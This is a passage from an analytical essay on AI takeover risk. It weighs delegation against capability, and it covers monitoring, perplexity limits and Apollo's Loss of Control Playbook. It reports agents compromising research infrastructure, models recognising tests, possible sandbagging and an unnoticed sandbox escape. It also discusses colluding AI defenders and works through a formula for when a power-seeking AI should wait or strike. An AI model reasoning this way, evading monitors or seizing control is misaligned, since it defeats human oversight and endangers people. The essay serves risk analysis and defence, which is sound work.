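A milder version of the problem has already occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It also expanded its monitoring. The agents had got past limits meant to contain them, but the company could still withdraw what it had delegated. It was easier, however, to take work away from one model than to reduce the amount of work that AI did. When OpenAI later put extra restrictions on its Astra models, researchers moved much of the computing power to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

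Greenblatt thinks people could plausibly keep control during the first stage of automation, especially if the company slowed down, and perhaps even once AI systems were somewhat more capable than humans. He is much more doubtful about controlling very superhuman systems that all want to take over. People would often have to follow these systems' instructions without understanding them, for example in a laboratory testing a new drug.

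### When it would be too late to intervene

In an online discussion, Greenblatt proposed calling AI "takeover-capable" once plausible interventions within a few months on known human-controlled institutions would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. This definition helps to answer whether humanity would already have lost if AI systems secretly controlled a company's computers.

Control of one company's computers usually falls short of a takeover. A government that learned of the problem could send in security experts, replace the managers or cut off the electricity. Greenblatt says that a rogue deployment inside OpenAI would not count if outsiders could defeat it by imposing better security. The AI systems would still depend on people for power and repairs, and would control only a small share of decisive capacity.

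They could meet the definition if their influence had spread. If copies were running on computers nobody knew about, or the company had already sold thousands of institutions a successor with the same hostile aims, securing the original data centre would come too late. Systems capable enough to build decisive weapons quickly could also meet it, even if everyone knew where those systems were.

Another participant in the discussion asked what could stop a country like China from building powerful AI in the long run, since it could develop its own supply chains and put data centres underground. Greenblatt replied that he counted delay as success. His definition depends on whether people could still act in time, so AI that doesn't meet it is not necessarily safe for ever. The definition also covers groups of people who could use AI to seize power almost immediately, which would be misuse rather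 than an AI takeover.

The definition depends on whether an intervention would work, but someone also has to intervene. A government that can't see inside a company may not know that it should act. Fast progress makes delay more harmful. If AI improves at twice the old rate and a government takes six months to act, the systems it faces will have advanced as much as they used to in a year.

### Computing power and experiments could slow progress

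Automating research might not produce a superintelligence quickly. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a company can copy an AI researcher much more easily than it can obtain the chips for another experiment. In early 2025, Greenblatt's median guess was that full automation would make progress about 20 times as fast for a few months or years. But in his 25th-percentile case, even brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for chips, and progress would be barely faster than before.

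Cotra uses a simple model to show how strong this limit could be. Let L be the amount of research labour and K the computing power available for experiments, and suppose that researchers find improvements at a rate of

√(L × K).

Overall progress depends both on finding improvements and on the computing power that goes into training, which AI researchers don't speed up directly. Cotra therefore estimates that researchers would have to find improvements two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If K stays the same, that takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

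If these estimates are right, the need for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas already cancel most of the benefit of automation, since a tenfold gain in labour only doubles progress. But they haven't stopped progress from accelerating. The limit would be tighter if labour and experiments combined by the harmonic mean, because even unlimited labour could then at most double the rate at which researchers find improvements. Cotra's estimate is already at or above that ceiling, so this limit seems unlikely unless extra computing power explains more of the acceleration than METR believes.

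Measures of activity can't settle the question. A reader discussing a post by Thomas Kwa of METR said that faster coding lets people test more product ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before. In August, OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher, but its computing power had also grown a lot. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and thinks computing power may matter more as other obstacles shrink. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

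Lifland and colleagues now expect an AI system that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Before METR's study, even their most aggressive model implied less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer from the study. This surprise is a good reason to take the new evidence seriously, but also to treat the new forecasts with caution.

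If computing power turns out to be the main constraint, AI systems could do most of a company's research for years without producing a superintelligence. They could still tamper with training or hide what they were doing, but people would have longer to notice, and the systems would need wide delegation outside the company to take over.

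## How delegation and the threshold move over time

More capable AI lowers the delegation threshold, so a society can become vulnerable to a takeover without delegating anything more. A society can also become vulnerable without any improvement in AI, if people keep giving AI more work and authority. In practice, delegation rises while the threshold falls, and the society becomes vulnerable when delegation reaches the threshold.

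### A worked example

In the contest model above, the threshold is 1/(1 + q) if strengths add and 1/(1 + √q) under Lanchester's square law, where q is how effectively AI systems use what they control compared with people. Suppose q starts at 1, the share of decisive capacity run by AI systems starts at 2%, and both double every year. Nobody has measured either quantity, so these numbers are only illustrative, and yearly doubling keeps the arithmetic easy.

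| Year | q | Share run by AI | Threshold if strengths add | Threshold under the square law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 4% | 33% | 41% |
| 2 | 4 | 8% | 20% | 33% |
| 3 | 8 | 16% | 11% | 26% |
| 4 | 16 | 32% | 6% | 20% |

If strengths add, the two lines cross when

0.02 × 2ᵗ = 1/(1 + 2ᵗ),

which happens after about 2.7 years, with AI systems running 13% of decisive capacity. Under the square law they cross after about 3.5 years, at 23%.

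After two years, the additive case still looks fairly safe, since AI systems run 8% and would need to run 20% to take over. They reach the threshold about nine months later. The gap closes quickly because the share they run rises while the share they need falls.

An error in the starting share changes the crossing date less than an error in the growth rates does. If AI systems ran 1% at the start instead of 2%, the additive crossing would come only about half a year later. If both quantities took two years to double instead of one, the crossing would take twice as long.

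### Freezing one of the two

Suppose people manage to stop one of the quantities while the other keeps doubling.

| What people do | Crossing if strengths add | Crossing under the square law |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze nothing | 2.7 years | 3.5 years |
| Freeze delegation at the start, at 2% | 5.6 years | 11.2 years |
| Freeze capability at the start, at q = 1 | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |
| Freeze delegation after two years, at 8% | 3.5 years | 7.0 years |
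| Freeze capability after two years, at q = 4 | 3.3 years | 4.1 years |

If delegation stayed at 2%, AI systems would have to become 49 times as effective as people to reach the threshold when strengths add, and 2,401 times as effective under the square law. If capability stayed at its starting level, the threshold would remain at 50% under both rules, and delegation would take 4.6 years to grow from 2% to 50%.

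If people freeze only delegation or only capability, their safety still depends on how far the other rises. Holding delegation at 2% keeps people safe indefinitely only if q never reaches 49, or 2,401 under the square law. q might stay below those values if it has an upper limit. Holding capability at q = 1 keeps people safe indefinitely only if they also stop delegating before AI systems run half of everything that matters.

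Freezing delegation later also delays the crossing by much less. Under the additive rule, a freeze at the start delays it by 2.9 years, and a freeze two years later by about ten months.

Acquired access weakens a freeze on delegation more than a freeze on capability. Suppose AI systems can take 4% of decisive capacity on their own. If delegation is frozen at 2%, they cross the additive line after 4.0 years instead of 5.6. If capability is frozen at its starting level, the same 4% brings the crossing forward by only about six weeks. Realistically, more capable systems would also be able to take more, so a freeze on delegation would lose its value faster than in this example.

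### Capability attracts delegation

In the example, delegation and capability grow independently. *Takeover Not Required* (2025), part of a series in which writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give their own views, argues that the two are closely linked. People give work to the best AI they can find or afford, and they switch when a better one appears. AI also makes switching easier, because it can convert old data and rebuild the software around a new model. A system powerful enough to threaten humanity would be the most capable one around, so people would probably have connected it to much of the economy already. It wouldn't have to seize the power grid, because people would have given it control.

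The essay illustrates the pressure to delegate with two investment firms that use equally good AIs to choose trades. One firm employs a team to study each recommendation and make sure people understand it before they act. The other does what its AI recommends without this review. Once the AIs are reliably better than human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can carry out hundreds or thousands more trades a day, and the first firm loses its customers, though it keeps control of its AI.

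More capable AI makes this worse, because its best recommendations are often ones people can't understand. A dog with a stomach ache could never work out that the cure involves a drug from an Amazonian fungus and a microscope from Japan. A company that accepts only plans its staff understand loses much of the benefit of using a very capable system.

Taking power back is also harder than handing it over. According to the MIRI essay, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes when Thomas Edison died in 1931. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover settled for one minute of voluntary dimming, even though a blackout didn't require anyone to believe in a disputed threat or any other country to agree. AI may become just as hard to switch off. If a hospital saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with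 it, removing the AI means letting 100 more patients die every week, even though nobody thought that death rate was a scandal before the AI arrived.

If the essay is right, delegation could grow faster than in the worked example. If people quadruple what they delegate each time q doubles, for instance, the additive crossing comes after about 1.8 years instead of 2.7. A freeze on delegation would also become harder to maintain, because each new model would make breaking the freeze more profitable. A freeze on capability, by contrast, would reduce the temptation to delegate.

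The claim that people will plug the most capable system into everything is too strong, though. A cheap older model may be better value for answering customers' emails, and a power company may take years to approve any change to its control room. AI companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. The essay accepts that different systems might continue to suit different jobs, but notes that each leading company is trying to build a system that is best at all jobs.

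Trading is also unusually easy to delegate, because the firm finds out within days whether the AI is making money. A navy can't learn in the same way whether an AI would fight a war well. But the example does illustrate a real problem with leaving the decision to each firm, which is that a company that trusts its AI blindly gets all the extra profit, while everyone would share the harm if many such systems later turned against people.

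### Slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor take a very different view of how quickly people will delegate. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because better methods have to become useful products, and organisations then have to change how they work before the products make much difference. A review in the online law journal Jotwell gives an example: somebody has to turn a new language model into a legal research tool, and then persuade law firms to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be particularly slow where mistakes are dangerous, because institutions and regulators limit how fast it can go.

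Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that capability is not the same as power. An AI system may be extremely good at planning, but people can still decide what to connect it to and which of its actions need approval. They expect people and organisations to stay in charge, with a growing share of human work devoted to controlling AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their companion essay, adds that a technology's effects on society also depend on how people respond to it. On this view, the two investment firms show one possible response to better AI, and laws, insurers or professional standards could change that response.

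Surveys of firms suggest that AI use is spreading quickly but is still shallow. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reproduces US Census Bureau figures showing that the share of American employers that had recently used AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. In Germany, the share of firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) by Destatis, the federal statistical office. At these rates, the share of firms using AI would double in about two years.

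Most of these firms have delegated little to AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of American firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. Two thirds used it only to support tasks, not to replace the workers doing them. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In a European Commission survey of small and medium-sized firms, most said that people still make the decisions (*EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

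None of these surveys measures the share of decisive capacity that AI systems run. They count a bakery that uses AI to write advertisements the same as a port that lets AI direct its cranes. They may also miss decisions that people make only formally, as when a minister approves everything an AI adviser recommends. Once 25% of firms use AI, that share can double only twice more, but the amount each firm delegates could keep growing for much longer. The number of firms using AI might therefore level off just as delegation becomes dangerous.

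Slow diffusion would help less than one might expect if capability kept growing quickly. If delegation in the worked example doubled every two years instead of every year, the additive crossing would come after 3.7 years instead of 2.7. The delay is only one year because the threshold would still fall just as fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor, however, don't expect capability to keep growing this way. They think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. To represent something closer to their view, suppose that q levels off at 4 and delegation doubles every five years. The lines then cross after about 17 years, which would give people much more time to notice failures and learn which jobs they should keep.

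But delegation and the threshold do still cross. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over most of the decision-making even of someone like Tim Cook, then the head of Apple. If so, slow diffusion would mostly delay extensive delegation rather than prevent it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that initially gradual effects need not stay gradual or resemble those of earlier technologies.

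The disagreement matters most for roughly human-level AI, which would probably need wide delegation to take over, and slow adoption would delay that delegation. A superintelligence that could gain access on its own might not have to wait for law firms and power companies to adopt AI.

### Defences can raise the threshold

The threshold can also rise, because q falls if the defenders improve. Suppose loyal AI that is one year behind the best AI helps people with everything they run. If AI effectiveness doubles every year, the attackers will stay twice as effective as the defenders, so the additive threshold will stay at 33% however capable AI becomes.

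Carlsmith makes this point about superintelligence in a later series of essays, *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He argues that slightly weaker AI systems would already have changed the world before the first superintelligence arrived, partly by preparing for it, whereas many discussions imagine it arriving in the world as it is today. The weaker systems could have strengthened computer security and tested the tools used to monitor the superintelligence, and they might still be watching it. Rival companies would probably have powerful AI too. He isn't sure how much of an advantage a superintelligence would have over many fast copies of an AI that was only somewhat better than people.

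Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, criticises them for assuming, without much argument, that other systems couldn't monitor or counter a single superintelligent AI. If other systems could, a superintelligence might need much more delegation to take over than in a scenario where one machine faces an unprepared world.

This protection depends on people using the weaker systems for defence before the stronger one arrives. Carlsmith's best guess is that even a barely superintelligent system could get through today's best containment "like butter". If a company went from ordinary models to superintelligence within weeks, it would have little time to use the weaker systems to improve its defences.

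Another risk of relying on AI defenders is that they might change sides. Suppose that AI systems run 30% of decisive capacity, with q = 4 and strengths that add. If all of them defect, they have a strength of 120 against 70 for the humans, and they win. If the rest stay loyal and defend the humans, the attackers need about 79% of the AI-run capacity to win. That margin is comfortable unless the attackers and defenders share a flaw that could make the defenders defect too.

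Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to avoid a single superintelligence that could easily take over, but will find it much harder to avoid depending on the good behaviour of AI systems as a group. Restricting a superintelligence would probably take a lot of work by AI systems nearly as capable, and those systems could cooperate with it instead.

He suggests ways to reduce this dependence. Some defenders could be AI systems that don't make plans of their own, or that care only about the task in front of them. Looking for a hidden flaw in code, for example, doesn't require long-term goals. People could also use ordinary software whose behaviour they can verify. Defence may sometimes be easy enough that a weaker system can hold off a stronger one. The more of the defence people can build in these ways, the less the threshold depends on the loyalty of AI systems that might want power.

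### Carlsmith's vulnerability conditions

Carlsmith calls the broader danger a global vulnerability condition. Humanity is in this condition when it keeps its power only because AI systems choose not to seize it, because people are actively restricting what the systems can do, or both. Stix and colleagues call a similar idea a state of vulnerability.

Carlsmith's global vulnerability condition begins before AI systems reach the delegation threshold, because it requires only that a takeover attempt would have a real chance of succeeding if people made no special effort to prevent it. He calls power-seeking "easy" only if it is very likely to succeed.

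These stages could follow each other quickly. Suppose, in the worked example, that a takeover attempt has a real chance once AI systems run half of what the additive threshold requires, and is very likely to succeed once they run twice the requirement. They would reach the first point after about 2.2 years and the second after about 3.3, little more than a year later.

How easy a takeover would be also affects an AI system's motives. A system that is almost certain to succeed has little reason to fear failure. If it also has many ways to take over, it can probably find one that avoids anything it is reluctant to do, such as lying. A system whose only plan is risky has more reason to fear failure, and it can't switch plans to avoid something it objects to. AI systems might therefore behave well near the threshold but less well far beyond it.

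Carlsmith also distinguishes unilateral from multilateral power-seeking. In the unilateral case, a single AI system can disempower humanity without help. Bostrom's superintelligence is the standard example. The danger then depends on how much that one system controls and how much more it could acquire, so the total amount that people have delegated to AI is a poor measure of it.

In the multilateral case, several systems have to seek power, and the combined delegation to them matters. Carlsmith suggests treating each copy of a model as a separate AI. By this definition, a takeover by thousands of copies installed in different workplaces is multilateral, even if they share the same weights. He makes an exception for a single copy that escapes and then multiplies, because the loss of control starts with one system.

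Multilateral power-seeking can be coordinated or uncoordinated. If one AI is supposed to check another's work and deliberately approves something harmful, the two are coordinating. They can do this without exchanging messages if each correctly predicts what the other will do. People can try to prevent coordination by monitoring communication between systems or giving them conflicting incentives.

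AIs might go rogue without coordinating. For example, one company's AI might go rogue, and when people ask another company's AI to help stop it, that AI might go rogue too, for its own reasons. Monitoring communication between the AIs wouldn't help, because there is none. But the defections have to happen close together. If they are several years apart, people can deal with the first AI and inspect the others before another one defects.

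Carlsmith expects the usual course of AI development to lead to some kind of global vulnerability. He doesn't think a takeover is certain, because people may succeed in restricting AI systems, and the systems may not want power. But he thinks it would be remarkable for humanity to enter such a condition at all.

### Waiting or acting early

As long as people delegate more every year, an AI system that wanted power would have a good reason to wait before trying to take it, because its chance of success should keep rising.

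The trade-off is easy to write down. Let p be the system's chance of success if it acts now and p′ its chance if it acts in a year. Let h be the chance that it loses its opportunity in the meantime. If it cares only about succeeding eventually, it should wait when

(1 − h) × p′ > p.

Suppose an AI system's takeover attempt has a 20% chance of success now and would have a 60% chance next year. The system should wait unless it has more than a 67% chance of losing its opportunity in the meantime. A year later, its chance of success is 60% and will rise only to 70% over the following year, so it should act if the risk of losing its opportunity is above 14%. Rapidly rising delegation therefore gives the system a reason to wait, which weakens as the growth slows.

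An AI system might lose its opportunity for a takeover if its company replaces it. AI companies release new models every few months, and a system that expects to be retired soon can't wait years for further delegation. Retraining that changed the system's goals could be just as bad for it. A system that expected its successors to share its goals would have less reason to act soon and could leave the attempt to them. Automated research inside AI companies could therefore give systems a reason to wait, if those systems found ways to pass on their goals.

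Rivals also create pressure to act. Sotala noted that a system may attempt a takeover even with a low chance of success, since another AI might otherwise move first. The pressure is weaker if the two systems want similar things or expect that they could divide power between them.

Better safeguards also make waiting less attractive, because they reduce the later chance of success. If a system has a 20% chance of succeeding now and expects only a 10% chance after security improves, it gains nothing from waiting, even if nobody is going to replace it. This creates a problem for people who want to reduce delegation. If they announce that they will take AI out of the armed forces in two years, any hostile system there has a reason to act within those two years. Withdrawing AI quickly would be safer in this respect, but people can't do that if the armed forces depend on it.

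The formula leaves out what happens if the system never attempts a takeover, or tries and fails. Carlsmith compares the system to an employee who has about a 50% chance of getting away with stealing $10 million from her company. She might decide against it because she likes her job, thinks stealing is wrong or is afraid of prison. An AI system might also prefer its existing role to a gamble, particularly if it could get much of what it wanted by working for people or bargaining with them. People can discourage an attempt by making cooperation more attractive as well as by making a takeover harder.

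A system might also misjudge its chances of success. Being good enough at engineering or computer security to threaten humanity doesn't guarantee that it is equally good at deciding when to act. It might attack far too early or hesitate until the opportunity had passed.

The first takeover attempt could also prompt others, as in Christiano's account of how defection spreads. Carlsmith adds that the remaining systems might expect people to tighten security after defeating the first attacker, so waiting would leave them worse off.

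An early takeover attempt that failed before others could join would give people valuable evidence and a chance to correct their mistakes. But they would be relying on luck as well as preparation, because even an attempt that was unlikely to succeed might work.

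## Whether to monitor capability, delegation or both

A government that wanted warning of an AI takeover could track how capable AI systems are, how much people have delegated to them, or both. The danger depends on both, so a government that tracked only one could miss growing danger.

### What each measure can warn of

Suppose the additive contest model above is correct and a government takes readings every three months in two hypothetical years. In the adoption year, AI stops improving at q = 1.5, so the threshold stays at 40%, but banks, ports and armies keep handing work to it. In the breakthrough year, AI systems run 3% of decisive capacity throughout, but their effectiveness doubles every three months.

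| Reading | Adoption year: share run by AI (threshold 40%) | Breakthrough year: q | Breakthrough year: threshold (AI runs 3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10% | 4 | 20% |
| April | 16% | 8 | 11% |
| July | 24% | 16 | 5.9% |
| October | 34% | 32 | 3.03% |
| January | 42% | 64 | 1.5% |

AI systems reach the threshold in early December of the adoption year and in early October of the breakthrough year. A government would get five identical readings in the adoption year if it tracked only capability, and in the breakthrough year if it tracked only delegation, so its readings would not show the danger increasing.

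The amount of warning also differs between the two years. Suppose an alarm goes off when AI systems run half of what they would need to run for a takeover. In the adoption year, it goes off in mid-May, nearly seven months before the crossing. In the breakthrough year, it goes off around the start of July, three months before. A government that published its figures once a year would miss the second alarm.

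Delegation figures are even less useful if AI systems can acquire access that nobody delegated to them. If they could take another 4% of decisive capacity this way, the crossing in the adoption year would come about six weeks earlier. In the breakthrough year, it would come four months earlier, in early June, before the alarm went off.

Adoption figures can give reasonable warning of a takeover by roughly human-level AI, because the wide delegation it would probably need takes years and is hard to hide. They work poorly for a superintelligence, which may need almost no delegation. In that case, the only useful warning comes before anyone runs the system, and it has to come from a measure of capability.

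### Capability thresholds at AI companies

AI companies already monitor capability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that the promise allowed for several kinds of threshold, including ones based on where a model is deployed. The leading companies' frameworks mostly use capability thresholds.

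Developers usually monitor capability by naming a dangerous ability in advance and testing each new model for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. The test result affects whether the developer may continue development or release the model, and with what safeguards.

Raman and colleagues found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all covered such weapons, cyberattacks and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two capability levels. A model at the "high" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "critical" level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and has also committed to assessing abilities that could help a model undermine human control. Anthropic's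 *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

These thresholds mostly describe a model by itself. Suppose two developers build equally capable models, and one sells its model to power companies while the other sells only to game designers. Both models would get the same test results, even though the power companies have delegated far more of what matters in a takeover. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which the company said in November it had met, is a partial exception because it depends on how fast research is moving.

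Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. They revised an earlier draft that focused on capability, partly because workshop participants and recent policy documents pointed to the cumulative effect of many AI systems working in critical fields, which no test of a single model would detect.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk, warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role these rules give them.

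### A limit based on perplexity

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

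Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next, its average loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

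and its perplexity is eᴸ. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure about the next token as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.1 and 2.

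The measure has already given one useful signal. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. However, the sample of private code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that OpenAI's measurement method might explain the change.

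The biggest weakness of perplexity is that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to reason, write code and carry out tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from training after pretraining. A government that relied on perplexity would have seen little change while AI went from chatting to doing long programming tasks.

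Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to the proposal in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss figures. He called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be the more dangerous path. His figures illustrate the first problem, since GPT-4o and o1, an early model trained to reason, both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

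In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this carried over to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of AI progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it would, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

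Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has an average loss of 1.2 per token, while one that splits it into 150 has an average of 0.8 and looks much closer to any fixed limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but each company would still be measuring on its own private code.

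Altman and Brockman haven't said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Perplexity is also difficult to use for preventing a takeover. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, and a perplexity score doesn't directly measure crucial capabilities in Sotala's sense, such as hacking, or the defences they would meet.

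### Models that recognise tests

Most capability tests assume the model is trying to do well. A model that recognises a test could hide what it can do, or behave well only while it thinks someone is watching.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports figures AISI published in December. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

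A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic therefore uses a stricter measure, in which an investigator examines the model's internal states and a judge decides whether awareness of a test shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. However, cheema finds no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without one, it is hard to know how far to discount good results.

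AISI also tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what they can reach, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded unnoticed, compared with below 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps. AISI used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.

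Reading a model's written reasoning helps less with monitoring than it used to. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model in the test managed problems that would take about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

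AISI drew on 25 interviews with experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May, and judged that existing oversight methods largely worked for the systems of the time. It also warned that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because nobody routinely tracks many of the properties that oversight depends on.

A model that recognizes a test can deliberately score below its real ability, but not above it. For example, it can't break into a well-protected computer by pretending to be better at hacking. Capability results are therefore best read as a minimum. Deliberate underperformance is probably less of a worry with perplexity, because it is measured on the raw model, before the training that teaches it to pursue tasks. Critics of perplexity tend to overlook this advantage.

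### The Loss of Control Playbook

Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *The Loss of Control Playbook* in November 2025. Stix and colleagues set capability thresholds aside because they think researchers understand too little about which abilities and tendencies of a model lead to loss of control. They focus instead on deployment context, affordances and permissions, because people can observe and change these external factors without that understanding.

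A model's deployment context is what people use it for and where. Stix and colleagues recommend first deciding whether the context is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, the armed forces or AI research, and then asking whether a failure could spread to other systems. They suggest threat modelling, which means working out in advance how things could go wrong, and red teaming, in which people attack their own system to find its weaknesses.

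Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world. For each one, an organisation should ask whether the task requires it and what else it would make possible, including harm. Permissions are the authority to use those affordances. A system should have only the permissions its job requires, a rule that computer security experts call least privilege. An organisation that wants to review less of a system's work should weigh the time saved against the added danger.

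A water company might want AI to schedule its pumps. The stakes are high, and a failure could spread, because hospitals and some power stations need water. The system needs pump readings and a way to change pump speeds, but not email. If the same control network also carries commands for chemical treatment, the company should block the system from sending them. The company could let the system change pump speeds by up to 10% by itself and require an engineer's approval for anything larger.

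The main advantage of this approach is that the water company doesn't need to know how intelligent the system is. Ignoring intelligence is also its main weakness, because the 10% limit works only if the system can't get round it. A much more capable system might break into the treatment controls, or persuade the engineer that it needs access to them. Stix and colleagues partly allow for this by warning about manipulated users.

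Capability also matters in their account of the long run. They define a state of vulnerability as one in which AI systems have acquired, or could acquire by themselves, enough access and ability to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment, meaning that the systems have aims their makers didn't intend, or an ordinary malfunction. Judging what a system could acquire by itself requires knowing how capable it is, so a regulator with a complete list of permissions but no capability results couldn't tell whether society was in this state.

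Stix and colleagues expect society to reach it eventually, because AI keeps improving and companies and governments have strong reasons to use AI in more important places. They also think perfect alignment wouldn't remove the danger, since nobody can rule out malfunctions beforehand. At best, people could then try to prevent anything from setting off the loss of control, and they would have to keep doing so indefinitely. Their suggestions include rules about acceptable uses, emergency plans that people can carry out quickly, testing before deployment, and constant monitoring by both people and AI.

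The playbook divides loss of control into three degrees, and takeover doesn't fit neatly into any of them. "Deviation" causes some harm but is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the defining example. A takeover that left most people alive but permanently without power would last too long to count as bounded, yet be less deadly than extinction. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, but their steps for limiting access would still make a takeover harder.

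### What delegation figures can miss

A government that followed the playbook would want to know how much autonomy AI agents have in practice. It could record how long an agent runs between human decisions, what share of its actions need approval, and how often people refuse it. Companies have begun to publish such figures. OpenAI, for example, counts how often researchers step in during its agents' longer tasks. But that count doesn't show whether a researcher stepped in because she was supervising closely or because the agent was stuck.

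A high approval rate is similarly ambiguous. If an official approves 98% of an AI adviser's recommendations, the adviser may be right 98% of the time, or the official may have stopped reading. An auditor can test this by slipping 40 clearly flawed recommendations into the official's queue. If the official rejects only four, she is probably examining about 10% of what she signs. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the adviser then has real authority over most of the rest. The auditor has to be able to stop a planted recommendation after it is signed, because carrying it out could do harm.

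The number of tasks delegated to AI can fall while the power delegated to it rises. For example, a bank's AI agents might answer a million customer emails a day and do nothing else. If the bank gave the emails to human staff but let the agents release 200 large payments a day without a signature, the number of delegated tasks would fall by 99.98%, yet the agents would have far more power. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the possible harm grows with an agent's access and with the stakes of its work, and a count of tasks measures neither.

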